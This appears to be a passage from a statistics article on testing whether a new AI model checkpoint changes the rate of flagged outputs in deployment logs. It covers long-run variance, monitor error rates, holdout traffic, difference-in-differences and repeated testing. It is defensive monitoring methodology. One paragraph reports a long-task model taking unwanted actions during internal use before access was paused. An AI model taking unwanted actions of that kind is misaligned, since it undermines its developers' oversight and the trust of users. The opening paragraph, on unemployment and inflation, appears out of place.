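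The data contain little information because unemployment and inflation move in swings that last for years. The period after the split includes both the 10% unemployment of late 2009 and the rates below 4% a decade later, and a few such swings are not enough to estimate a long-run average precisely. The test also compares averages over decades, so it can miss a temporary rise, such as the several years of higher unemployment that the crisis clearly caused.

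The same can happen with a flag rate that drifts over months, since a checkpoint may be in service for only a few weeks. The developer should report the confidence interval as well as the p-value. If the interval includes a worrying rise, the developer should also say that the log data are inconclusive.

The split date must be chosen without looking at the data, because picking the date with the largest jump would produce many false alarms. A release date meets this condition. The test also assumes that the two samples are independent, but the last days before a release can be correlated with the first days after it. This correlation matters little in practice. With 28 days on each side and a lag-1 correlation of 0.5, it lowers the true variance of the difference by about 2%, which makes the test slightly conservative.

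### What a before-and-after test cannot separate

Even a highly significant result shows only that the flag rate changed around the time of the release. The cause could be the checkpoint, a new group of users, a news event or a change in the monitor. A larger sample doesn't help distinguish these causes.

The monitor is a particular problem because developers often improve it along with the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that took unwanted actions during internal use. OpenAI paused access, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole trajectories and then restored limited access. Better monitoring could raise the number of flags while better alignment lowers it, so the raw counts from before and after these changes would not be comparable.

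When violations are rare, a small change in the monitor can greatly change the flag rate. If 0.5% of outputs are violations, and the monitor catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, the flag rate is 0.90%. An update that cuts the wrong flags to 0.2% lowers the flag rate to 0.60%, a fall of a third with no change in the model. As with a grader that changes version, the developer can rescore stored outputs from both periods with one monitor. People should also check a sample of flagged and unflagged outputs from each checkpoint, because a change in the model's writing style can change the monitor's error rate.

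### Running both checkpoints at once

The best way to control for outside changes is to keep serving a random share of the traffic with the old checkpoint. The developer then applies the paired test to the daily differences $d_t=r_{B,t}-r_{A,t}$, where $r_{A,t}$ and $r_{B,t}$ are the flag rates of the old and new checkpoints on day $t$. Weekly cycles, news events and changes in the monitor affect both rates, so they largely cancel in $d_t$.

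A disturbance cancels exactly in the difference between the two rates only if it adds the same amount to both. If an event doubles rates of 1.0% and 1.2%, the difference grows from 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Comparing the logarithms of the rates handles such proportional changes better, if every day has enough flags.

The comparison also depends on how the developer divides the traffic. Assigning each conversation at random puts every large client in both groups. Assigning whole clients gives each one a consistent experience, but chance can then leave the groups very different. Suppose one client sends a fifth of all traffic and has a flag rate of 3%, while everyone else has 0.5%. If the rest of the traffic splits equally, the group with this client has a flag rate of 1.33% and the other has 0.5%, even if both use the same checkpoint. This gap is present every day, so the long-run variance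 of the differences does not include it.

### Difference in differences

A period before the release, when both groups still use the old checkpoint, reveals any lasting gap between them. The developer subtracts the average difference before the release from the average difference after it:

$$\hat\Delta=\bar d_{\text{after}}-\bar d_{\text{before}}$$

Economists call this a difference in differences. Hounyo and Kim point out that it is a two-sample comparison of the series $d_t$ before and after the change. The Welch-type test therefore applies directly, with a separate long-run variance for each period.

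Liu and Sun, in *A Simple and Trustworthy Asymptotic t Test in Difference-in-Differences Regressions*, instead estimate one long-run variance from the whole series. Ordinary waves that run across both periods are correlated with the before-and-after contrast, so the statistic would not follow a t-distribution. They transform the waves to remove this correlation. The threshold then comes from an ordinary t-table with $K$ degrees of freedom, where $K$ is chosen as in Sun's rule with a stated false-alarm limit. Their theory requires many time periods, with a similar number before and after the change, but works with few or many users.

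Both methods assume that the gap between the groups would have stayed the same without the new checkpoint. Economists call this assumption parallel paths. It fails if, for example, a large client in one group launches a new product in the week of the release. Plotting the daily differences before the release shows whether the gap was stable until then, but not whether it would have stayed stable without the new checkpoint.

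Subtracting the pre-release difference adds noise, so with periods of equal length and equal variance, the difference in differences has twice the variance of the simple difference after the release. It is still worth using when the developer assigned whole clients or couldn't randomize at all, but the simple difference is better when the developer randomly assigned individual conversations.

### A worked example

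A service handles 20,000 conversations a day. The flag rate is 1.00% in the 28 days before a release and 1.15% for the new checkpoint in the 28 days after it. Daily rates have a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and their long-run variance is four times their ordinary variance, as in an autoregression with $r=0.6$. In the last two rows of the table, half of the clients stay on the old checkpoint, and their flag rate rises from 1.02% before the release to 1.11% after it. The clients who receive the new checkpoint have a flag rate of 0.98% before the release. For simplicity, the daily differences between the two groups contain only independent sampling noise.

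| Comparison | Difference, points | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after, conversations independent | 0.15 | 0.019 | – | <0.001 |
| Before and after, days independent | 0.15 | 0.040 | 54 | <0.001 |
| Before and after, long-run variance | 0.15 | 0.080 | 6 | 0.11 |
| New against old on the same days | 0.04 | 0.028 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Difference in differences | 0.08 | 0.039 | 6 | 0.08 |

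The last three rows use three cosines for each series. With the long-run variance, the rise is uncertain, though it looks certain if we treat conversations or days as independent. The old checkpoint's rate also rose, from 1.02% to 1.11%, so the new checkpoint did not cause all of the increase.

The same-day comparison has a standard error about a third as large as that of the before-and-after test. Its threshold is higher, at 3.18 instead of 2.45, but its 95% interval is still narrower, at ±0.09 points instead of ±0.20. But the difference in differences is the fairest of these estimates because the developer assigned whole clients. It suggests a rise of 0.08 points but does not rule out zero.

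A smaller control group makes the daily comparison less precise. If only 10% of the traffic stayed on the old checkpoint, the standard error from sampling noise would be two-thirds larger than with an even split. A developer who believes that the new checkpoint is safer may accept this to move most users to it quickly.

### Repeated looks at a live log

A developer with a dashboard may be tempted to test the log every day as it grows, but each new test is another chance of a false alarm. If the checkpoints are equally safe and the long-run variance is known, equally spaced tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm 13% of the time with four tests, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. These rates are lower than for independent tests because each test includes the earlier data, but a false alarm is certain if testing continues indefinitely. In practice the first tests are even less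 reliable, because a few days of data give a very poor estimate of the long-run variance.

The developer can fix the dates of the looks in advance and use a higher threshold. For four equally spaced looks with a known variance, a threshold of 2.36 at each look keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The Bonferroni correction gives 2.50 and doesn't require equal spacing. But with only three degrees of freedom, the Bonferroni threshold is 5.39, so the test would detect only very large changes.

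Data from before the release can solve much of this problem. If the developer divides the traffic into the same two groups for six months while both still use the old checkpoint, the Lazarus rule allows 12 cosines for the 182 daily differences. The Bonferroni threshold for four looks then falls to 2.93. The variance estimate is also ready on the first day, and the developer can use the same data to measure how often the test gives false alarms on this service. This assumes that the differences fluctuate in the same way after the release, which the developer should check as new data arrive.

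An urgent alarm can use a looser threshold than a test of whether the new checkpoint caused a rise in dangerous outputs. If pausing a release for a day does little harm and missing a rise does a lot, the developer may sensibly accept a false alarm every few weeks.
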